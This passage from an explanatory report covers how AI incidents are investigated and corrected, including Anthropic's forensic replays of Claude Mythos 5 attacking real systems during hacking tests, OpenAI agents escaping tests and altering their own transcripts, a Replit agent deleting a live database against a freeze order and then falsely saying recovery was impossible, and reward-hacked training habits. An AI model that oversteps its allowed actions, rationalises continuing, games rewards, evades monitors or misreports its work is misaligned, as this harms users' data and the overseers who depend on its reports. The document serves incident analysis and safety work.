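McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, adds that the framework led the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards. McGregor founded the AIID and so has an interest in presenting it as influential, but also acknowledges its limits. The plan was for companies and governments to contribute reports of their own incidents, but after eight years this has not happened as McGregor had hoped, partly because companies fear liability.

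Evidence that incident databases have changed products or rules is much harder to find. McGregor credits the database with helping thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build safer systems, but names no product that a developer changed or rule that a regulator wrote because of an entry. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since an engineer who reads about a failure and avoids it has little reason to tell anyone. The effects of an incident can also be mistaken for effects of the database that lists it. Australia announced its AI regulator after the breach of its health website, and would probably have done so even if no database had recorded the breach.

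## How do investigators find out why an AI system misbehaved?

A news story or database entry usually records what an AI system did and whom it harmed. To prevent a repeat, investigators also have to find out why it happened. Root-cause analysis is the search for the underlying conditions that produced an incident, beyond its immediate trigger. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, factories and power stations, and most of their methods also work for AI agents. The hard part is explaining the model's behavior, because nobody can read the causes of that behavior directly from the model's weights.

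### Three ways to look for a cause

Suppose a dental clinic tells its AI agent to "clear Dr Osei's Friday" because Osei will be away. The clinic wants the agent to move the 30 patients booked that day to other days. The booking system's rescheduling function is down, so the agent cancels all 30 appointments and reports that Friday is clear. The patients get a cancellation message and no new date.

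The simplest method is to keep asking why. Toyota made this popular as the "five whys", though the number is only a guide:

1. Why did the patients lose their appointments? The agent cancelled them instead of moving them.
2. Why did it cancel them? Rescheduling had failed, and cancelling also left the day empty.
3. Why didn't it stop and ask? Its training had mostly rewarded it for finishing tasks.
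4. Why had the developer trained it that way? The developer's tests counted finished tasks and ignored whether the agent knew when to stop.

This is quick, and it goes further than "the agent made a mistake", but it follows only one line of questioning. At step 2, another investigator might have asked why rescheduling had failed and recommended a new server. Someone else might have asked why the agent could cancel 30 appointments without approval. Each would be right about part of the problem. The answer at step 3 is also only a guess until somebody tests it.

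A fault tree shows the different combinations of faults that could produce a harmful event. The investigator starts with the event and works backwards. Faults joined by "and" must all occur, while any one of the faults joined by "or" is enough. In the clinic's case, the messages go out only if the agent cancels the appointments and the receptionist misses this. The agent might cancel because rescheduling is down or because it misreads the request.

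If the investigator can estimate how often each fault occurs, the tree also shows which repair would help most. Say rescheduling is down for 4% of requests, and the agent then cancels a quarter of the time. It misreads another 1% of requests, and the receptionist misses half of all wrongful cancellations. The chance that a request ends badly is:

(0.04 × 0.25 + 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.01

| Change | Requests that end badly |
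|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| Rescheduling never fails | 1 in 200 |
| A manager must approve bulk cancellations, and rejects 90% of the wrongful ones | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying by 0.5 assumes that the receptionist is equally likely to catch a cancellation whatever else has gone wrong. If the fault that disables rescheduling also freezes the receptionist's screen, the receptionist will miss every cancellation on those days, and the risk rises to 1.5 in 100. Fault trees often go wrong this way because one hidden cause can disable two safeguards that look independent.

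Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a systems approach that treats safety as a problem of control rather than looking for one broken part. The investigator writes down the constraints that should have held and asks why the people and machines responsible for each one failed to enforce it. Here the constraint is that no patient should lose an appointment without being offered another. The booking system allowed bulk cancellations because receptionists occasionally need them. The clinic's manager assumed the agent would ask before doing anything drastic, and the developer assumed the clinic would limit what the agent could do. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but together they left nobody enforcing the constraint, and a new server would not change that.

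The systems approach takes longer than the other two, and it can turn up so many contributing causes that nobody knows which to fix first. It suits AI agents fairly well, though, because an agent can cause harm even when all the software around it is working as designed.

### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues drew on methods from aviation to build a framework for analyzing incidents involving AI agents. Aviation investigators trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's decisions. The framework has three groups of factors. System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and are closest to the harm in the chain of causes.

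| Factor | What investigators examine | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the code around the model | Training rewarded finished tasks; the instructions did not cover failed tools |
| Context | How the user defined the task, the tools, the information available | "Clear" was ambiguous; rescheduling was down; the agent could cancel in bulk |
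| Cognition: observation | Did the agent notice the relevant facts? | Yes, it read the error message |
| Cognition: understanding | Did it grasp what they meant? | Perhaps not, if it took "clear" to mean an empty diary |
| Cognition: decision | Did it choose sensibly? | No, it should have asked |
| Cognition: execution | Did it carry out its choice correctly? | Yes, it cancelled the right 30 appointments |

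Ezell and colleagues use these "cognitive" categories to describe visible flaws and suggest explanations that investigators can test, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. For example, the clinic could repeat the task with the instruction "move Dr Osei's Friday patients to other days". If the agent still cancelled the appointments whenever rescheduling was down, the ambiguous word would not be the main cause.

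Sorting factors into the three groups also helps show who can make each repair. The clinic can word its requests more carefully, the booking company can restrict bulk cancellations, and the developer can change the training. Some factors fit two groups, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting them wherever that helps identify a useful repair.

System factors are often the hardest to establish. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator using a fault tree with one box for each change could easily have missed this combined effect.

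### What a model says about itself

Investigators can put an AI model back in nearly the same situation many times, which plane crash investigators cannot do with a pilot. They can repeat the task with one detail changed, as in the earlier example of the misdirected payment, and they can start from any step of the transcript.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls investigating why a model misbehaved "model forensics". It argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model is misaligned (acting against its developer's intentions), because the model may have had a benign reason. When researchers have looked further into worrying behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations.

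Anthropic, by contrast, gave a fairly benign explanation in July 2026 for the break-ins during its hacking tests, then a more worrying one in September after much more investigation. Most of that investigation concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package on PyPI.

Anthropic began by reading the chains of thought. Mythos 5 described the results of its tool calls as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, and in another 27% it did not address whether they were simulated. When it met PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups, it wrote that they smelled "like the REAL internet". One action later it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, but then reasoned its way back to believing that the internet was simulated. In five other places it noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though none of these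 steps was itself harmful.

A model does not write down everything that affects its behavior, so the researchers also asked the model questions. They cut the transcript off at a chosen step, inserted a question from a person and recorded the model's answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to roughly 15% by about the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened.

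The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

These results are good evidence that the model's statements were unreliable, but poor evidence about what it "really" believed. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a pointed one. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time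 that nobody had. The second question may have made the model consider something it had overlooked, or it may just have signalled which answer the researchers wanted.

### Re-running the model with different evidence

Replays avoid some of this difficulty because they measure what the model does. Anthropic edited the transcripts at important moments and let the model continue many times from each version.

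Anthropic used replays to directly test the July explanation that Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. If this was right, convincing the model that the systems were real should have made it stop. Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

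When the researchers added a line stating that Mythos 5 had reached a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Uploading the package on the chance that the target wasn't real was still reckless, even if one could argue that the model was willing to avoid real targets and only needed clearer information.

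Opus 4.7 needed a different explanation. It had correctly recognised that the company was real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
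| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model's behavior depended mostly on whether it thought it had permission. None of the original instructions said which systems it could attack, which suggests a simple fix, but reminding Mythos 5 of the permitted targets had only a brief effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue.

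Replays can also show that a good outcome was partly luck. Anthropic had reported in July that the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. In replays of up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of it stopping within 200 actions would have been about 68% (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68). If the chances were closely linked, a model that failed to stop the first time might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

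Anthropic found a cause outside the model in another replay. The research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving the model with an impossible task. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its impossible task during the January incident, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the attempt. The model tried to give up seven more times.

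An important weakness of all these replays is that the model continues from a transcript that already contains its earlier misbehavior, which may make it more likely to misbehave than it would be from a fresh start. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the results of tool calls, which may not have been realistic. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between versions of a transcript, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both versions similarly.

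### Looking inside the model

Anthropic's last method examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns these numbers into a short written description. Another measures how closely they resemble the pattern that usually comes before a given word, such as "probably".

Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the first tool's description indicated that something was real, although the model had not written this. The second tool found signs of uncertainty slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%).

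This is weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The tool that writes the descriptions can make things up. Some of them described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been describing that text. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic's researchers say they trust chains of thought and answers to questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. The replays seem more valuable for finding causes, because they change one thing at a time. They showed that the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation could not fully explain what it did.

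### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. The September assessment still identifies the open internet connection as the trigger but describes the models' behavior as misaligned in two ways. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

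In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the July account focused on context, and the September account added cognition. Both matter for prevention. Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation cannot protect anyone when a model is meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately enabled access in its July test, and that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

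Even in its revision, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It also regards the two kinds of misalignment as more severe forms of behavior it already knew about. Its pre-release tests missed the problem because none included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

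Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript to help others check its conclusions. It also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models through them. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exact rates mean little, because the AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right this time when they concluded that they were in a simulation.

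### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the system factors that had made Mythos 5 behave this way. It did not find a single root cause.

One suspected cause was that training had rewarded biased reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers found mild versions of it in training, most often when the model broke a rule after reasoning that the tests would not check for the violation. But the share of training episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% near the end. If training had consistently rewarded it, the share should have risen.

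Behavior more like the incident appeared in a small group of computer-use training tasks, some of which were impossible because of design faults. In these tasks, the model sometimes guessed passwords or used a colleague's credit card, and justified this by writing that the website was not real, which was true in training. Only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained such behavior, so it is hard to know how much it mattered.

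The most informative finding is that Anthropic staff had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chose to release the one without some early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. For example, the other version was rewarded in some cases only if it accepted that a task was impossible. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

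Later, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. The removal explains why Anthropic failed to reduce the tendency, but not where it came from, since several older Claude models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale.

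Anthropic also suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to do this, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. No ordinary Claude model, including Mythos 5, did so. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of attack, but not that it caused Anthropic's incidents.

Investigators following Leveson's approach would examine the people around the model as closely as the model itself. The September assessment focuses on the model and has much less about, for example, who should have been reading the test network's logs.

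### Who should investigate?

A developer knows its models better than anyone else, but it also has a stake in what an investigation finds, because an operational failure usually damages a company less than a misaligned product does. Anthropic corrected its own account within six weeks, but outsiders cannot count on every company to do that.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal that METR published a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators should find out what the agents did and why, which training produced the behavior, and whether the planned repairs would work. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.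 Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The investigation at OpenAI was one of the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues agreed terms with the company on July 29 and published on August 26. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to study more data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

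The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's response, the full extent of the security breach, and how training had produced the behavior.

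The investigators still learned much about the context. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package service and then to one another. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. A root-cause analysis should follow up this kind of system factor, but it was out of scope.

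The investigators also could not run the internal research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could not do the kind of replays that changed Anthropic's conclusions, so they had to rely on what the agents had written and done.

### AI analysts

Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that without AI they could not have done the work in the time available.

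The errors followed a pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code and gave the change a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

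About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not notice their analysts lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if they had. Future investigators could reduce this risk by having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis and by checking a random sample of its conclusions by hand. Neither check would help much if different models shared the same bias.

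### Is this independent enough?

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It also suggested changes to the structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they describe one such removal, which concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

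METR's terms at Anthropic look considerably better. The September agreement, which was to run for eight weeks with an option to extend, gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would also have access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

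The table compares both arrangements with an air-accident investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | US air accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Four incidents, with access to other transcripts | The board decides |
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks or more | Often one to two years |
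| Evidence | What OpenAI agreed to supply | Access similar to an employee's | The board can demand it by law |
| Company's control over the report | Can remove any non-public information | Can remove information in agreed categories | None over the findings |
| Published result | After four weeks | None apparent by early December | Preliminary report after about 30 days, then a final one |

Good access does not guarantee an informative public report. In November METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study,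 a broader right than the October announcement suggests.

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall far short of those of an air-accident investigation and that nobody should call the result independent. OpenAI decided what the investigators could see, and it could refuse to invite them next time. That gives investigators a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if they take no money from it. The company can still tell the public that outsiders have examined the incident.

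The investigators reply that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and set an excellent precedent. The results partly support them. Within a month, the public had an account that differed from OpenAI's on the agents' motive and revealed that agents had altered their own transcripts. An investigation with full powers might have taken a year to publish anything so detailed, and developers would have trained several new models by then.

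OpenAI's work is most fairly compared with the safety board's preliminary report, which also appears after about a month and does not settle the cause. By that standard, the work was impressive. But the board must then keep investigating until it issues a final report, whereas OpenAI has not committed to any outside investigation of how training produced the behavior. Some other gaps are closing one at a time. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

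A legal duty could make the second stage routine. The EU's Code of Practice requires a root-cause analysis, but this does not fill that role because the company does it itself. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the Code in 2025, the EU had not yet explained how companies should do the analysis or what information to use.

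## How can a faulty model be withdrawn and its actions undone?

A developer can start correcting a failure before anyone knows its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o while still investigating why it had made the model so flattering. Withdrawing a model is one of four corrections, each dealing with a different part of the harm.

| Correction | What it deals with | Case |
|---|---|---|
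| Stop the running agent | Harm in progress | Anthropic halts its hacking tests, July 2026 |
| Roll back or restrict the model | The same fault in other conversations or runs | OpenAI restores an earlier GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Undo the agent's actions | Damage already done | A Replit customer recovers a deleted database, July 2025 |
| Change the training or the system | The next occurrence | Replit separates test data from live data, July 2025 |

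The order matters. If a company restores a database while the faulty agent is still running, the agent may damage it again.

### Stopping a running agent

An engineer can stop most ordinary programs by ending one process. An agent may also have started other agents, scheduled work for later or saved passwords somewhere else, so a full stop takes several steps:

1. Block the agent's next tool call.
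2. End the run, along with any other agents it started.
3. Cancel every password and key the agent used or found, and cut its network connections.
4. Copy the logs and the state of the machines before anyone wipes them.
5. Search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new account or a program that is still running.
6. Check records the agent could not have altered, to confirm that the activity has ended.

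OpenAI had trouble with several of these in July 2026. The company took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and ten days after the alert it was still finding versions of the research model to shut down. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate agents, and to write a policy that software can enforce automatically. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If the operator discards each machine after one run, an agent has fewer places to leave something behind.

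Blocking one action is much weaker than ending the run. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier can deny an action, but the agent sees the reason and may try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user what to do. Anthropic tested this classifier on records of its own incidents and found it would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. If the denials were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be denied, and so trigger the question to the user, would have been 29% for Mythos 5 (0.66³ ≈ 0.29) and about 1 in 3,000 for the research model.

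In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would still have broadly stopped Mythos 5, but it did not test how often the model could get around a block. The newer classifier that Anthropic uses in its own tests ends the whole task, so the model cannot try again.

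The risk of interrupting an agent partway through a job matters more as shutdown becomes automatic. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the company's end goal.

### Stopping and restarting a whole programme

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026, because it suspected a problem, a day before it identified the three incidents. OpenAI's staff had more information than that on June 27 but let their run continue.

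Anthropic also paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. Each environment consists of tasks, tools and a way of scoring the model's results. By August 31 most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still off, pending human review or a better version of the monitoring software.

Restarting safely is harder than stopping. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents found another way out within a day or so. Anthropic now asks outside testers to look for unknown weaknesses first. Before an evaluation, the model should try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, since agents facing impossible tasks often look for a solution outside the permitted area. Anthropic wants limits written as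 instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). Such claims turned out to be false in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and an instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It reported that the pause had caused significant costs and delays to its research. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to restart early, which is a good reason to decide in advance who can approve a restart and what evidence they need.

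### Rolling back a model

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

By Sunday, staff saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday (The Decoder, 2025).

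OpenAI's tests before the release and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial probably misled OpenAI because it shared a flaw with the training. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials judge models by the same kind of ratings. People often like agreement, so a flattering model could score well in both the training and the trial.

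OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### What makes rollback possible, and what it costs

To replace a faulty model, the developer needs a stored earlier version that still works. This requires the old model's weights, its matching software, instructions and safety filters, and enough computers to serve every user. Someone with the authority to order the rollback must also be available at any hour.

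A staged release, in which a few users get the new version first, limits how many people a fault can reach. But it reveals only faults common enough to appear in a small group. If a fault affects one conversation in 50,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 conversations, there is an 82% chance that it will not appear. The GPT-4o trial shows that even a common fault can go unnoticed if the developer is measuring the wrong thing.

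Rollback also removes any improvements in the new version. OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update to make better use of memory and more recent data, but it had to withdraw those changes along with the flattery. It could not remove only the faulty part, because it suspected that several changes had caused the problem in combination.

Rolling back a model can also undo a security fix. Suppose version 8 resists a jailbreak that worked on version 7. If the developer returns to version 7, the jailbreak works again, and by then more attackers may know about it. Businesses that have built products around version 8 may also get worse results from the same instructions on version 7. These problems grow the longer a version is in use, so fast detection makes rollback less disruptive as well as more useful.

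A less drastic option is to keep the model but restrict it. Anthropic left Mythos 5 available to some partners without safeguards against hacking, and was still writing rules for those partners in late August. OpenAI went further and quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This reduced the risk of another attack, but it may also be why the outside investigators could not replay the model's decisions.

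### When the fault is in the instructions

Changing a model's instructions is usually much faster than replacing the model, as OpenAI's Sunday-night patch suggests, but such a change can introduce a fault just as quickly.

On July 7, 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The change accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. The update was live for 16 hours, which means xAI disabled the bot at around 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed.

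To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and compared the results. It blamed three passages, which told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. Under these instructions, a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. xAI removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions. According to The Decoder, the new instructions told Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and to assume that the media and posts on X were biased.

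About a week later, xAI reported two more faults in Grok 4, its latest model (Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found the viral story about it calling itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. xAI changed the instructions again. The first repair had corrected Grok's instructions, but the original posts had already spread across the web, where Grok could find them.

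xAI had also promised better controls only two months earlier. In May 2025 Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. It said it would add checks before such changes and monitor Grok constantly. In July, staff noticed the new fault within about half a day, so the monitoring may have helped, but the checks did not prevent a bad update. One possible reason is that the old instructions returned through a change to the code, which a reviewer looking only for edits to the instructions could have missed.

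### Recovering deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database despite Lemkin's order to freeze all changes and eleven warnings in capital letters not to make any. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

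The agent then falsely wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and that customers could restore a whole project with one click.

The recovery worked because the backups were outside the agent's control. But Lemkin nearly gave up on the data because he also relied on the agent for advice on how to recover it. SaaStr concludes that companies should verify their recovery procedures without relying on an AI system's knowledge. A simple way to do this is to restore a backup as a drill and write down the steps.

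Replit has since improved its backups. Its release note *September 4, 2026* (2026) describes an option that saves a full copy of a live database once a day. Customers who rely on these copies could still lose up to 24 hours of new data. They also have to turn the feature on and choose how long to keep each copy. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have only corrupted copies.

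Restoring the wrong copy can also cause damage. Replit asks customers to type "restore" before it switches the database. It also keeps the data that the backup replaces, although customers need its support staff to recover it. Keeping this data also helps investigators, because the damaged database may be their best evidence of what the agent did.

### Backups, reversible transactions and compensating actions

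Many of an agent's actions affect people and systems outside the database, so undoing them can take more than restoring a backup. A reversible transaction is a change that somebody can cancel before it becomes final, such as a card payment the bank has not yet settled. A compensating action, such as a refund or a correction, makes up for an action that nobody can cancel.

Suppose an online plant shop asks its agent to cut prices by 10%. At 1 p.m. the agent cuts 500 prices to 10% of what they were, so that a €40 plant costs €4 instead of €36, and emails the offer to 3,000 customers. By the time staff stop the agent at 3 p.m., the shop has sold 80 of the €40 plants for €4 each and shipped 15 of them. The last backup is from 2 a.m., and the shop took 120 orders at the right prices between then and 1 p.m.

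| Damage | How the shop repairs it | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| 500 wrong prices | Copies the old prices from the backup and applies the correct discount | Nothing |
| 65 orders not yet shipped | Cancels the payments before the bank settles them | Some customers' goodwill |
| 15 orders already shipped | Asks customers to return the plants or pay the difference | Up to €480, if they all refuse |
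| 3,000 emails | Sends a correction | Customers have already read the offer |

Restoring the whole backup would have fixed the prices but deleted the records of all 200 orders since 2 a.m., including the 120 correct ones. To avoid this, the shop needs a log of exactly what the agent changed.

Delay also makes repairs more expensive. If nobody had noticed until all 80 plants had left the shop, the possible loss would have risen from €480 to €2,560.

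The shop could prevent most of this by making the agent's actions easier to reverse. The agent could submit price changes as a draft that takes effect after ten minutes unless somebody objects. Anyone who saw the summary "500 prices will fall by 90%" would probably object. Emails can't be unsent, so the shop could require a person to approve any message to more than 50 customers. A company that sorts actions this way can let agents work quickly where mistakes are easy to undo, and save its staff's attention for the rest.

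### Changing the system or the training

Replit mainly changed its system. SaaStr had not realised that the agent's development work and the live app shared one database. Within three days of the deletion, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two, and Replit's current instructions confirm that changes made during development no longer directly alter live data. This protects customers if the agent fails to follow instructions again, but does not make it follow them. Replit also introduced a planning mode in which the agent can only discuss changes, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

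A developer can change a model's training to correct the behavior itself. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and changed the environments that had taught it these habits. Without those changes, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

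This rollback was less disruptive than OpenAI's because it happened before release. Anthropic lost three days of computing, but no customers depended on the discarded version.

By April, Anthropic had a backlog of flawed environments and had also discovered that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in some runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged over 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

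Despite this serious clean-up effort, Mythos 5 attacked real systems in AISI's test in July. Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented worse behavior and that gaps in it contributed to the attacks. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat is some evidence that the clean-up helped, because its training used 80 flawed environments from Anthropic's real collection. This suggests that removing such environments is worthwhile, but not that it is enough to make a model safe.

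Training against escape attempts could likewise teach a model to avoid the monitor instead of staying in its sandbox. To reduce this risk, Anthropic modified its escape classifier before using it in training, but it has not described the changes.

### Do the fixes hold?

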